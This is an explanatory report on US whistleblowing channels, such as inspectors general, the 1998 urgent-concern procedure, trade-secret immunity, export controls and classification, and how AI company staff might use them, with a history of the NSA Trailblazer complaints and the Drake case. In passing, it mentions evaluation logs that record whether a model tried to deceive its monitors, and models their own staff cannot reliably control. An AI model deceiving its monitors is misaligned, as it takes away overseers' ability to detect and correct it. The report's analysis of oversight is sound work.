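# National-security whistleblowing channels as a model for disclosing sensitive AI information

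## Three kinds of secret and who may lawfully hear them

National-security whistleblowing channels let people who hold United States government secrets report wrongdoing to someone authorised to hear it, without making the secrets public. A person inside an intelligence agency can go to an inspector general (IG), who investigates misconduct within a federal agency and reports to both the agency head and Congress. The matter can then reach the House and Senate committees that oversee the agencies. Staff at AI companies mostly fall outside these channels. In June 2026, the government put export controls on two models made by the AI developer Anthropic, and a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified test of frontier models. These events made it a practical question whether AI company staff need something similar.

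Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that an unreleased model is dangerous. The evidence is in test logs that also contain details of how the company trained the model and which of its safeguards fail. The engineer wants to show the logs to an outsider with some authority. Whether that is lawful depends on whether the logs contain trade secrets, export-controlled technology, classified information or some mixture, because each kind of secret has different rules on who may see it.

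Real employees are already close to this position. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. The researchers' letter said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns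 or speaking out, and gave few specifics. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argued that under voluntary oversight a company shares only what it likes. An outsider can hardly judge who is right about the firings because so little of the evidence is public. But OpenAI both set the rules in dispute and decided whether its staff had broken them.

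### What counts as sensitive AI information

The most obvious secret is a model's weights, the learned numerical parameters that make up the trained system. Anyone who steals the file and has the hardware can run the model. Training methods are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls them algorithmic insights, meaning novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some apply before or during training (a new architecture, a better way to clean data), some afterwards (fine-tuning with human feedback) and some when the model runs (ways to make it faster or improve its answers). Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights,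 which yield one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power and staff to use it.

Two other kinds of information matter more to a whistleblower than either of these. Evaluation results record what a model did under test, including whether it could carry out a cyberattack or tried to deceive its monitors. Security flaws are known ways to bypass the model's safeguards or break into the company's systems. Evidence of danger will usually take one of these forms, so the engineer will seldom need to hand over weights. But a log showing why a model misbehaves may also show how the company trained it.

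Even if nobody copies a file, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some insights away, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The experts they consulted rated such human routes as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from amateurs to the most capable states. A company therefore has legitimate security reasons to police what its staff tell outsiders, but the same rules can keep a warning from getting out. Their report's central remedy is compartmentalisation, which leaves fewer people with the complete picture and so probably fewer who can recognise a danger that appears only when someone puts the pieces together.

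### Trade secrets

A company can create a trade secret without any official's approval. Under the U.S. Code (2021), nearly all technical and business information can qualify, including methods, processes and code, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and the secrecy gives it economic value. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treats even facts that an employee has only memorised as potential trade secrets. The owner decides who may hear its trade secrets, usually through confidentiality agreements.

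The criminal penalties are mostly aimed at theft for economic gain and spying for foreign governments. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, an individual faces up to 10 years in prison for taking a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, intending or knowing that this will harm the owner. The maximum is 15 years and a $5 million fine if the person intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit. An engineer who takes test logs to a regulator isn't trying to benefit anyone economically, so the 10-year offence is a poor fit. A civil suit is more likely. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the U.S. Code lets a court add exemplary damages of up to twice the ordinary award, plus the company's legal fees.

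In 2016, Congress gave whistleblowers immunity under every federal and state trade-secret law, at section 1833(b) of Title 18. It applies when a person discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers court filings made under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation may give the secret to a lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal. Contractors and consultants count as employees under this provision. Employers must give notice of the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer there to a policy document on reporting. An employer that does neither cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee who wasn't given notice.

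Courts have applied the exception. *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes a 2018 ruling by a federal court in Pennsylvania. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer countersued because she had let her lawyer see company secrets. The court found her disclosure, which followed a court order, consistent with the immunity.

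The exception leaves a large gap for the engineer, though, because it requires a suspected violation of law. A company that trains a model its own staff cannot reliably control, and keeps the results to itself, may have broken no law. The text of the immunity does not cover an engineer who reports this to a federal official, even sincerely. The exception also limits who may receive the disclosure. METR is neither an official nor a lawyer, and although the statute allows indirect disclosure to an official, an evaluator working for the company would be an unusual intermediary.

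The immunity also covers only liability under trade-secret law. It does not forbid the company to fire the engineer, and on its face it is not a defence to a suit for breach of contract. Except as it expressly provides, it does not authorise anything that another law prohibits, and the U.S. Code gives unlawful access to material as an example. Export controls and classification rules therefore still bind the engineer.

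### Export-controlled technology

Here the government, mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricts what both the company and its staff may share with foreign recipients. Under the definition on the bureau's *Deemed exports* page, anyone who shares controlled technology or source code with a foreign person makes a deemed export, even if both are in the United States. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule. The bureau's *Deemed Exports* guidance also exempts people with the legal status of "protected individuals", as well as fundamental research of the sort that scientists ordinarily publish, which would not include research that a company keeps secret.

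A deemed export is easy to commit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* regulation covers technology and source code, but not object code (the compiled program that a machine runs). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* provision, a conversation can count as a release, and so can letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals the technology. An engineer in San Francisco who explains controlled training code to a colleague there on a work visa has exported it.

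The definition depends on who receives the technology, regardless of motive. An American official is not a foreign person, so taking controlled logs to a federal agency is not normally an export. Before sharing them with evaluators, researchers or journalists, the engineer would have to know the nationality and residence status of everyone who might read the material.

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* provision, a wilful violation of export controls carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A mistake can also bring a civil fine, which does not require wilfulness. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page, the civil maximum in January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

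### Classified information

Only the government can classify information, and only under conditions that the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets. An authorised official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause identifiable damage to national security. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also fall within a listed category, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security.

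For AI companies, the most important condition for classification is that the government must own the information, have produced it or had it produced, or have it under its control. A company's private test results do not become classified because they are alarming, and a company cannot mark its own documents Secret. Results it produces for the government can be classified. If a contractor produces information that seems to need classification, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Officials can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard.

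Access to classified information has three requirements. An agency must find the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. The person must sign an approved nondisclosure agreement, normally Standard Form 312 (SF 312). The person must also have a need to know the particular information. A lawyer with a Top Secret clearance may not read the engineer's folder without a need to know what is in it. Federal nondisclosure agreements must also include an anti-gag statement, which states that the agreement does not override whistleblower rights.

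The White House order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. It also encourages people who hold improperly classified information to challenge its status, with an impartial review and a right of appeal. The order does not let a holder decide alone that a secret is improper and pass it on, and a leak does not automatically declassify the information. Someone who discloses it without authority can lose their clearance and job, and the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for giving national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it.

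### A lawful disclosure and a leak

People with classified evidence of wrongdoing may disclose it only to recipients that Congress and the executive branch have designated. These include the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies and the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG), who covers matters under the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the official who oversees those agencies. They also include the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the top two members of each committee, hears some of the most closely held matters.

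A person may report more here than under the trade-secret immunity. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a legislative history by a Congressional Research Service analyst, lists what qualifies: violations of law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, and substantial danger to public health and safety. The engineer would want to use the last category, since it does not require anyone to have broken a law. Policy disputes and disagreements with management do not qualify, and a warning that a model is too risky to train could be classed as either a report of danger or a disagreement of this kind.

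Protection depends on the route as much as on the content. An intelligence employee is protected when taking a true account to an inspector general by the prescribed procedure, but not when giving its classified details to a newspaper. DeVine presents the usual argument for this arrangement, which is that staff who trust the official route are more likely to use it and so keep the secrets safe, while staff who distrust it may stay silent or go outside official channels. The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether staff do trust the route. It also concerns only employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies, which excludes an engineer whose company does no work for those agencies, however serious the danger.

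One folder can fall under several legal regimes at once. If the engineer's logs contain only company secrets, a state prosecutor may receive them in confidence as evidence of a suspected crime. If the logs include controlled source code, the engineer must also keep them from any foreign person in the prosecutor's office. If any results come from a classified government test, neither the prosecutor nor the engineer's lawyer may see those results without clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know.

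| | Trade secret | Export-controlled technology | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the limit | The company that owns the secret | The federal government, mainly the Commerce Department | An authorised federal official |
| Who may receive it | Anyone the owner permits; officials and lawyers, in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals; other people in the US if a licence or exemption allows | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know |
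| Main penalties for an individual | Civil damages; up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if it is for a foreign government's benefit | Civil fines; up to 20 years in prison and $1 million if wilful | Loss of clearance and job; up to 10 years in prison for the usual Espionage Act offence |

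## The 1998 procedure for taking an urgent concern to Congress

The main procedure for taking classified evidence of wrongdoing from an intelligence agency to Congress comes from the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress passed in October 1998. An employee files a complaint with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and pass it to the head of the agency. The head has 7 days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The complaint must be about an "urgent concern", which roughly means a serious problem in an intelligence activity. Three statutes now contain the procedure: a general one in section 416 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, and two in Title 50, section 3033 for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community and section 3517 for the Central Intelligence Agency. Congress has amended all three repeatedly,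 and they still differ in places.

### Why Congress passed the Act

Until the mid-1990s, intelligence staff who went straight to the committees relied on an unwritten understanding. Managers might discourage them but, as far as the House Intelligence Committee knew, did not punish them, according to its report on the bill, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998). In November 1996 an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, undermined this understanding. A panel had requested the opinion while reviewing the case of a State Department official who had allegedly disclosed secrets to a member of the House committee. The office concluded that no Act of Congress could give lower-ranking officials a right to pass national security information to a member of Congress without permission, because the Constitution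 gives the President ultimate control of that information.

The Senate tried to overrule this by statute. In 1997 it passed a provision requiring the President to tell staff that they could lawfully disclose classified evidence of wrongdoing to the oversight committees. The White House threatened a veto, and negotiators from the two chambers replaced the provision with a non-binding statement. In March 1998 the Senate passed a modified version 93 to 1, and the White House threatened to veto that too.

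Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee, instead asked junior and mid-level intelligence officers what would encourage them to report serious problems. They were reluctant to go outside their agencies and wanted a protected path through their own inspectors general. Goss wrote a bill to create one. A Justice Department witness accepted that this bill, unlike the Senate's, was constitutional as introduced, but that version acknowledged that an agency head could block a disclosure in exceptional circumstances.

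Administration lawyers wanted that blocking power because a whistleblower might reveal a covert action that the President had disclosed only to a few congressional leaders, or alert a suspected spy to an investigation. A leak could have wrecked Henry Kissinger's secret talks with China. The House Intelligence Committee found these examples compelling but removed the power anyway, because it thought an agency head with such worries should raise them with the committee directly. The committee also changed the procedure from the only route to Congress, as in the original bill, to an additional one.

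The procedure follows a compromise from the Inspector General Act of 1978, under which inspectors general report serious problems to the agency head, who may add comments but must pass the reports on to Congress. The executive branch sees each complaint first, but Congress has not conceded any power to stop one. Neither side gave up its constitutional position. In findings enacted with the 1998 Act and set out in the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2021), Congress declared that "no basis in law exists" for requiring staff to get permission before they tell the committees about wrongdoing. But the Senate committee behind the 1978 compromise had left room for a President to claim privilege over particular information, case by case. The procedure therefore depends on agency heads forwarding what they receive, and the Act does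 not say what happens if the President tells an agency head not to.

### Who may file, and with whom

Which inspector general a person goes to depends on where they work. Section 416 of the U.S. Code and its CIA counterpart provide the following options, each of which also covers the staff of the agency's contractors.

| Where the person works | Who may receive the complaint |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office or National Security Agency (NSA) | The Defense Department's IG, or the agency's own IG acting for that office |
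| Federal Bureau of Investigation | The Justice Department's IG |
| CIA | The CIA's IG |
| Any intelligence agency, including those above | The ICIG |

An NSA analyst can therefore choose among three offices, and the choice can determine which official sees the complaint before Congress does. For example, a CIA officer's complaint goes through the CIA director if the officer files it with the CIA's inspector general, but through the DNI if the officer files it with the ICIG.

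In December 2024, Congress opened the procedure to former employees whose complaints concern the period when they worked for the government. The general statute also covers former contractors on the same terms. Complaints must be in writing, but an inspector general must help anyone who has trouble writing one and, if a written complaint isn't feasible, make a record of a spoken one.

The same amendments also cover people who learn of wrongdoing from material they had no clearance to see. If such a person takes the information to an intelligence inspector general while following the security rules, the law now treats the disclosure as authorised. It does not excuse breaking the rules on removing, keeping or storing the material.

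AI company staff could file if their company has a contract with an intelligence agency, because each of them is then "an employee of a contractor". The procedure's text does not require them to work on the contract personally. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* section also lets the ICIG accept complaints from any person about activities under the DNI's authority, but a complaint from an outsider does not start the 21-day procedure, and nobody has to send it to Congress by a deadline.

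### What counts as an urgent concern

The same section defines an urgent concern as any of the following:

- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, deficiency or violation of law or executive order that relates to the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy.
- A false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding of information from it, on a material fact about an intelligence activity's funding, administration or operation.
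- Reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern through this procedure.

The first category is broad, since a "deficiency" need not be illegal. Suppose an analyst discovers that an agency is choosing surveillance targets with an AI model that regularly misidentifies people. The analyst could report this even if no law forbids using a bad model. An analyst who thinks that agencies should never use AI to choose targets has a policy disagreement, which the definition excludes. Many real complaints would fall between these two cases, and the statute has no test for separating them. The House Intelligence Committee explained the exclusion in 1998 only by saying that it reflected the jurisdiction of the intelligence committees.

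The bigger obstacle for the engineer is that the problem must concern a federal intelligence activity. Training a dangerous model for a company's own commercial purposes does not qualify, even if the company also holds an intelligence contract. The engineer could report that the NSA is relying on a model with a serious flaw, but probably not that the company is about to train a worse one.

Until December 2022, the definition covered only problems involving classified information, and a complaint to the ICIG also had to concern something within the DNI's responsibility and authority. The authorisation act for fiscal 2023 removed both conditions. DeVine points out that removing the second lets the ICIG take complaints about intelligence activities that matter to national security generally, whoever runs them.

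Readers of the general statute can easily miss this. Congress reorganised that part of Title 5 on 27 December 2022, four days after changing the definition, but used the text as it stood in October 2021. The printed version of section 416 in the U.S. Code therefore still refers to "classified information", and the newer wording appears only in a note below it. DeVine treats the definitions in the three statutes as equivalent in substance.

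### The 21 days

The 21 days are the sum of two deadlines, and the clock does not necessarily start when the employee files.

| Before the clock starts | Day 0 | By day 14 | By day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee files a written complaint. An IG who receives it on behalf of the Defense Department's IG has 7 days to pass it on. | The employee confirms to the IG an intention to report the matter to Congress. | The IG decides whether the complaint appears credible and sends it, with that finding, to the agency head or DNI. | The agency head or DNI forwards it to both intelligence committees, with any comments. |

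Before December 2024, the 14 days ran from the day the inspector general received the complaint. Waiting for the employee to confirm presumably spares inspectors general from treating every complaint as one meant for Congress, but an employee who does not know about this step may wait without realizing that the 14 days have not started. The official guidance may not help, because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* gives the older rule and tells people to file by telephone.

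The inspector general has 14 days to decide only whether the complaint "appears credible", which is a lower bar than finding it true. An office could hardly investigate most serious allegations properly in that time. The House committee's version of the bill allowed 60 days, but the committee still intended the inspector general to have only a limited power to judge credibility. At each stage, the inspector general must tell the employee within three days what has happened.

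Under the original Act, an inspector general sent the agency head only the complaints that appeared credible. Since 2001, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the inspector general has had to send every complaint, along with the finding on its credibility. The agency head must then forward to Congress whatever the inspector general sends. Read literally, this means that Congress should receive even the complaints that an inspector general did not find credible. However, the same statutes give employees who made such complaints a separate right to contact the committees, which they would hardly need if forwarding were automatic.

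The authorisation act for fiscal 2014 partly addressed the problem of complaints about the agency head. An agency head who decides that a complaint creates a conflict of interest must return it to the inspector general, who then sends it to the DNI and, for agencies within the Defense Department, to the Secretary of Defense as well. This relies on the agency head to recognise the conflict. The U.S. Code likewise names the DNI as the substitute recipient for CIA complaints. But the ICIG's own statute has no such rule, so a complaint filed there about the DNI still goes through the DNI. This gap became relevant in 2025, when someone filed a complaint about the DNI.

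All three statutes also bar courts from reviewing actions that the inspector general or agency head takes under the procedure, and none sets a penalty for missing a deadline.

### Security directions and direct contact

Under the current text of the procedure, an employee may take a classified complaint directly to the congressional committees only if the inspector general either does not find it credible or does not send it to the agency head or DNI in accurate form.

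Even then, before contacting the committees, the employee must send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact them. The employee must also obtain security directions from the agency head, again through the inspector general, and follow them. These directions cover how to reach the committees "in accordance with appropriate security practices", which presumably means such things as where to meet and which committee staff have the right clearances. In 1998 the House Intelligence Committee said that an employee could take both steps anonymously, with the inspector general as intermediary.

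The requirement is reasonable because a person who has never briefed Congress may not know which members or staff can hear about a particular programme, and a careless telephone call could expose a source. But the official who gives the directions may be the one whose agency the complaint criticises. Under the text, that official may not refuse but has no deadline, and the employee may not go ahead without the directions. An agency head could therefore keep the employee waiting indefinitely by doing nothing.

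Section 306 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require inspectors general to provide security guidance within seven calendar days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own authorisation bill on 20 July. As of 11 November 2026, the ICIG statute still had no such deadline.

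Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a member of the Senate committee, voted against the bill. In his office's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026), he complained that it left out bipartisan whistleblower protections that the committee's bills had included for years.

A seven-day limit would also leave a more serious gap. Suppose the inspector general finds a complaint credible and sends it accurately to the DNI, who does not forward it to Congress. Neither condition for direct contact applies, because both concern what the inspector general did. The House committee seems to have intended a broader right. Its 1998 report said that an employee could go to the committees whenever the complaint had not reached Congress, or had not reached it accurately, and that the employee alone would judge the accuracy. The enacted wording does not say this.

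Two other provisions reduce the gap. Since 2014, a person who has filed a complaint may tell any member of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that it exists and when it was filed. The person may not use this provision to reveal the contents, but committee members can at least ask where the complaint is. The U.S. Code also requires the ICIG to notify the committees immediately of any dispute with the DNI that affects the ICIG's duties and that the two cannot resolve. Either provision could lead to political pressure on a DNI who withholds a complaint, but neither gives the committees the complaint itself.

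Whether an employee may bypass the procedure is still contested. Congress's 1998 findings support the employee, and the House committee expected direct approaches to be tolerated again. The Justice Department took the position in 1996 that the President must be able to control such disclosures. A 2014 law against reprisals lists the intelligence committees and their members among the permitted recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who relied on that law to skip the inspector general would still be taking a serious risk, because a mistake could lead to prosecution or the loss of a security clearance.

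The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wants Congress to let whistleblowers go directly to any congressional committee with jurisdiction. Its fact sheet, *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, calls the requirement to go through an inspector general and alert the agency an unnecessary burden. POGO's draft amendment would not fully achieve this, because it adds committees to the list of recipients but keeps the conditions for contacting them. The fact sheet also doesn't address whether every such committee could handle highly classified material as safely as the intelligence committees can.

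### Who decides whether a concern is urgent

For more than two decades, the statutes did not say who had the final word within the executive branch on whether a complaint met the definition of an urgent concern. An agency head who disagreed with the inspector general could therefore claim to have no duty to forward the complaint. The Justice Department took this view of the Ukraine complaint in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), advising that the matter did not relate to an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority and that the DNI therefore did not have to send it to Congress.

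Congress responded in the authorisation act for fiscal 2022, which became law in March 2022. Within the executive branch, the inspector general who receives a complaint now has "sole authority" to decide whether it is an urgent concern. The provision appears in the ICIG and CIA statutes and, for the general statute, in the note beneath section 416. This amendment strengthened the procedure more than any other, because it removed the simplest lawful-looking reason for an agency head to withhold a complaint.

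The amendment has limits, though. A President can claim executive privilege without disputing the definition of an urgent concern, and DeVine notes that Presidents have claimed constitutional authority to limit what classified information reaches Congress. The amendment also doesn't say what happens to a complaint that an inspector general finds credible but not urgent. The right to contact the committees directly depends on whether the inspector general finds the complaint credible and transmits it accurately, with no mention of urgency. DeVine infers from the 1998 findings that Congress wanted staff to have a secure way to report allegations, whether or not they were classed as urgent. The findings do suggest this, but an express rule would protect employees better.

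Sole authority also makes the independence of inspectors general more important, because no one else in the executive branch can correct an inspector general who wrongly decides that a complaint is not urgent. The authorisation act for fiscal 2010, which created the ICIG, gave the office only partial independence. The President appoints the ICIG with the Senate's consent, and only the President can remove the ICIG, after giving the committees 30 days' notice and reasons. Since December 2022, those reasons have had to be detailed and specific to the case. But the ICIG works under the DNI's general supervision, and the DNI may stop an ICIG investigation to protect vital national security interests. The DNI must explain such a decision to the committees within seven days.

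The December 2022 amendments also restricted how a President may suspend an inspector general from duty or choose a temporary replacement. Congress enacted the fiscal 2026 intelligence authorisation as part of that year's defence authorisation act, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. Yet neither the ICIG statute nor the U.S. Code's *Inspector General for Agency* section, which covers the CIA, lists any amendment after December 2024.

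### A route without a remedy

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence staff a procedure for reporting urgent concerns to Congress but little protection for using it. DeVine finds no specific provision against reprisal in the Act. Congress had already excluded intelligence staff from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most other federal employees.

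The Act did not let an employee sue over retaliation or give any official the power to restore her job. The House committee nevertheless predicted that the new procedure would reduce, "if not eliminate", the fears that drove staff to go around official channels. By including reprisal in the definition of an urgent concern, it meant to force agency heads to report any retaliation to Congress, a duty they could not delegate. An officer whose manager demoted her for filing a complaint could file a second complaint about the demotion, and the head of the same agency would have to forward it. The committees might then hold a hearing or put pressure on the agency.

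The officers the committee consulted had asked for a secure channel and for protection from professional harm, both official and unofficial. Congress gave them the channel in 1998, but the first specific protections against reprisal came in 2012, from a presidential directive.

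## The NSA complaints of 2002 to 2013

In September 2002, three retired NSA employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance system called Trailblazer. The auditors agreed with much of the complaint. But in 2007 the FBI searched the complainants' homes, and in 2010 the Justice Department prosecuted Thomas Drake, an NSA executive who had helped the auditors. After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents to the press in 2013, his defenders cited Drake's treatment as proof that the official channels did not work.

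### The Trailblazer audit

The complaint arose from a dispute over how the NSA should handle the growing volume of digital communications. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later sued for the records and wrote an account that is openly hostile to the agency's leaders. According to this account, William Binney, Edward Loomis and Kirk Wiebe had a working prototype called ThinThread by 1999, which looked for links between people of interest and discarded the rest. Diane Roark, who worked for the House Intelligence Committee, helped secure about $3 million for it. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, preferred Trailblazer, a larger programme that relied on private industry. He wrote in his memoir that ThinThread would not scale and that a trial had produced too many false positives.

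The NSA stopped developing ThinThread three weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001. By Loomis's account, managers then put parts of it into a warrantless surveillance programme and left out the software that protected Americans' privacy. The three men retired that October. They tried and failed to get a hearing from the congressional inquiry into the attacks, and then they and Roark filed a complaint through the inspector general's hotline. As former employees, the men could not yet use the 1998 procedure, so nobody had a deadline for telling Congress about the complaint. Roark already worked for one of the committees that the procedure was meant to inform. The Cato analyst blames that committee's chairman, Porter Goss, who had written the 1998 bill, for failing to investigate fully.

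The Department of Defense Inspector General took the complaint seriously. Its audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), appeared 27 months after the complaint. The auditors examined allegations that the NSA had wasted money, disregarded solutions to urgent security needs, and altered or suppressed studies. Government censors removed most of their conclusions from the public version, but the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* quotes the main ones. The auditors concluded that the NSA was spending inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available, and that it might be developing a less capable long-term system that would take longer to build and cost significantly more.

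It is harder to show that the audit changed anything. The NSA rejected two of the audit's six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part, although it agreed to set up an independent review team before Trailblazer's next milestone. Its director replied that leading experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. By July 2001, a study ordered by the House committee had already found Trailblazer poorly executed, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem.

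Privacy protections, one of the complainants' concerns, were also apparently not a significant part of the audit, according to emptywheel's *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer*, a blog post on the released text. Many of the NSA and contractor staff the auditors interviewed asked them to withhold their names because they feared retaliation from managers.

### What happened to Drake

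Drake joined the NSA as a senior executive in 2001 and took his concerns to its leaders, then to members of Congress and their staff. When that failed, he joined the complaint to the inspector general. Because he still worked at the agency, he asked the office to keep his part anonymous, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016). Between January 2003 and December 2004, he gave the auditors test reports and emails. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, a later inquiry into how the NSA treated him, records that he helped the auditors get information the programme's staff had not readily provided.

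Drake also talked to a reporter without telling the other complainants, although they had discussed going to the press, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). After the Baltimore Sun published a series of articles about the NSA in 2006, the agency's security staff identified Drake as a person of interest. FBI agents searched his home on 28 November 2007. He admitted giving the reporter unclassified material, some of it marked for official use only, and accepted that he might have passed on something classified.

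The NSA suspended his access to classified information on the day of the search. The next day it put him on paid leave, which ended his teaching post at the National Defense University. In April 2008 it told him it was revoking his clearance and proposed to dismiss him. He resigned two days later.

In 2010 the Justice Department indicted Drake on ten felony counts. His lawyer Jesselyn Radack, quoted in Type Investigations' *Obama's Crackdown on Whistle-Blowers* (2013), stressed that prosecutors had accused him of keeping information for possible disclosure, not of disclosing it. According to the Project On Government Oversight, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with his help to the auditors. This should worry anyone who plans to use an inspector general, because a person who reports waste needs documents to prove it, but the right to report does not include a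 right to keep classified papers at home.

Shortly before trial, prosecutors dropped all ten felony counts against Drake, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (2011) dates the plea bargain to 9 June 2011. Drake did not go to prison, but he lost his government career and was working in an Apple store when The Intercept wrote about him in 2017.

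Because Drake used both an inspector general and a newspaper, his case can't show that going to the inspector general alone would have been dangerous. The other complainants are a better comparison. The Intercept reports that the FBI raided all their homes too, and Type Investigations found that none of the group was ever convicted of leaking classified information. They had already retired, so they had no NSA jobs to lose. Still, if the complaint led the FBI to them, a search by armed federal agents was a severe consequence of filing a complaint that auditors largely upheld.

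### Crane's allegations and the official findings

John Crane, an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, had handled Drake's disclosures. In 2016 he publicly alleged that his colleagues had exposed Drake, a confidential source, to prosecution by giving Drake's identity to the Justice Department. He also alleged that they withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after the indictment, and lied about this to a federal judge.

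The Inspector General Act forbids an inspector general from revealing an employee's identity without consent, unless disclosure is unavoidable during an investigation. But DeVine explains that the newer statute for the ICIG also allows disclosure to a Justice Department official responsible for deciding whether to prosecute. An employee who reports to the ICIG today therefore has no firm legal assurance that prosecutors will not learn who complained.

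The claim about evidence arose from Drake's defence, when his lawyers wanted records of his work with the auditors that might have shown why he had the documents. According to Truthout's *Possible Pentagon Destruction of Evidence in NSA Leak Case Probed*, the Justice Department told the judge that the office had destroyed most of the paper files under a standard policy. In 2016, according to The Intercept's *Government Watchdog Conducting New Investigation Into Pentagon Whistleblower Retaliation* (2016), the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers, found a "substantial likelihood" that senior Pentagon officials had broken laws or rules by destroying records. It referred the matter to the Justice Department's inspector general.

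Two years later the Special Counsel closed the case in the officials' favour. The Justice Department's inspector general had found no evidence that the Pentagon office improperly destroyed documents from the audit, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018). The Special Counsel called the findings reasonable, though his reviewers had some concerns about how the office preserved records. Crane accused both bodies of shielding inspectors general from scrutiny. Henry Shelley, one of the officials he had named, said the outcome vindicated him.

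The best available evidence therefore did not support Crane's charge about the destroyed files. His charge about Drake's name is less settled, because the case the Special Counsel referred concerned false statements about the files and obstruction of an investigation. The Pentagon office fired Crane in 2013, and he said in Government Executive's *Fired Pentagon Whistleblower Goes Public in Attack on IG’s Office* (2016) that officials had lied under oath to have him removed. Lynne Halbrooks, a former acting inspector general whom he accused, called his allegations false.

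The inspector general's office also had to decide whether the NSA had punished Drake for helping its auditors. His lawyers complained in December 2010, but the office declined to investigate while he faced prosecution and did not start until March 2012. It accepted that his disclosures to the auditors were protected. But it concluded that they had played no part in the loss of his clearance or the proposal to dismiss him, because the NSA officials who made those decisions testified that they had not known about the disclosures. Drake replied that he had openly visited the auditors' temporary office at NSA headquarters about 12 times.

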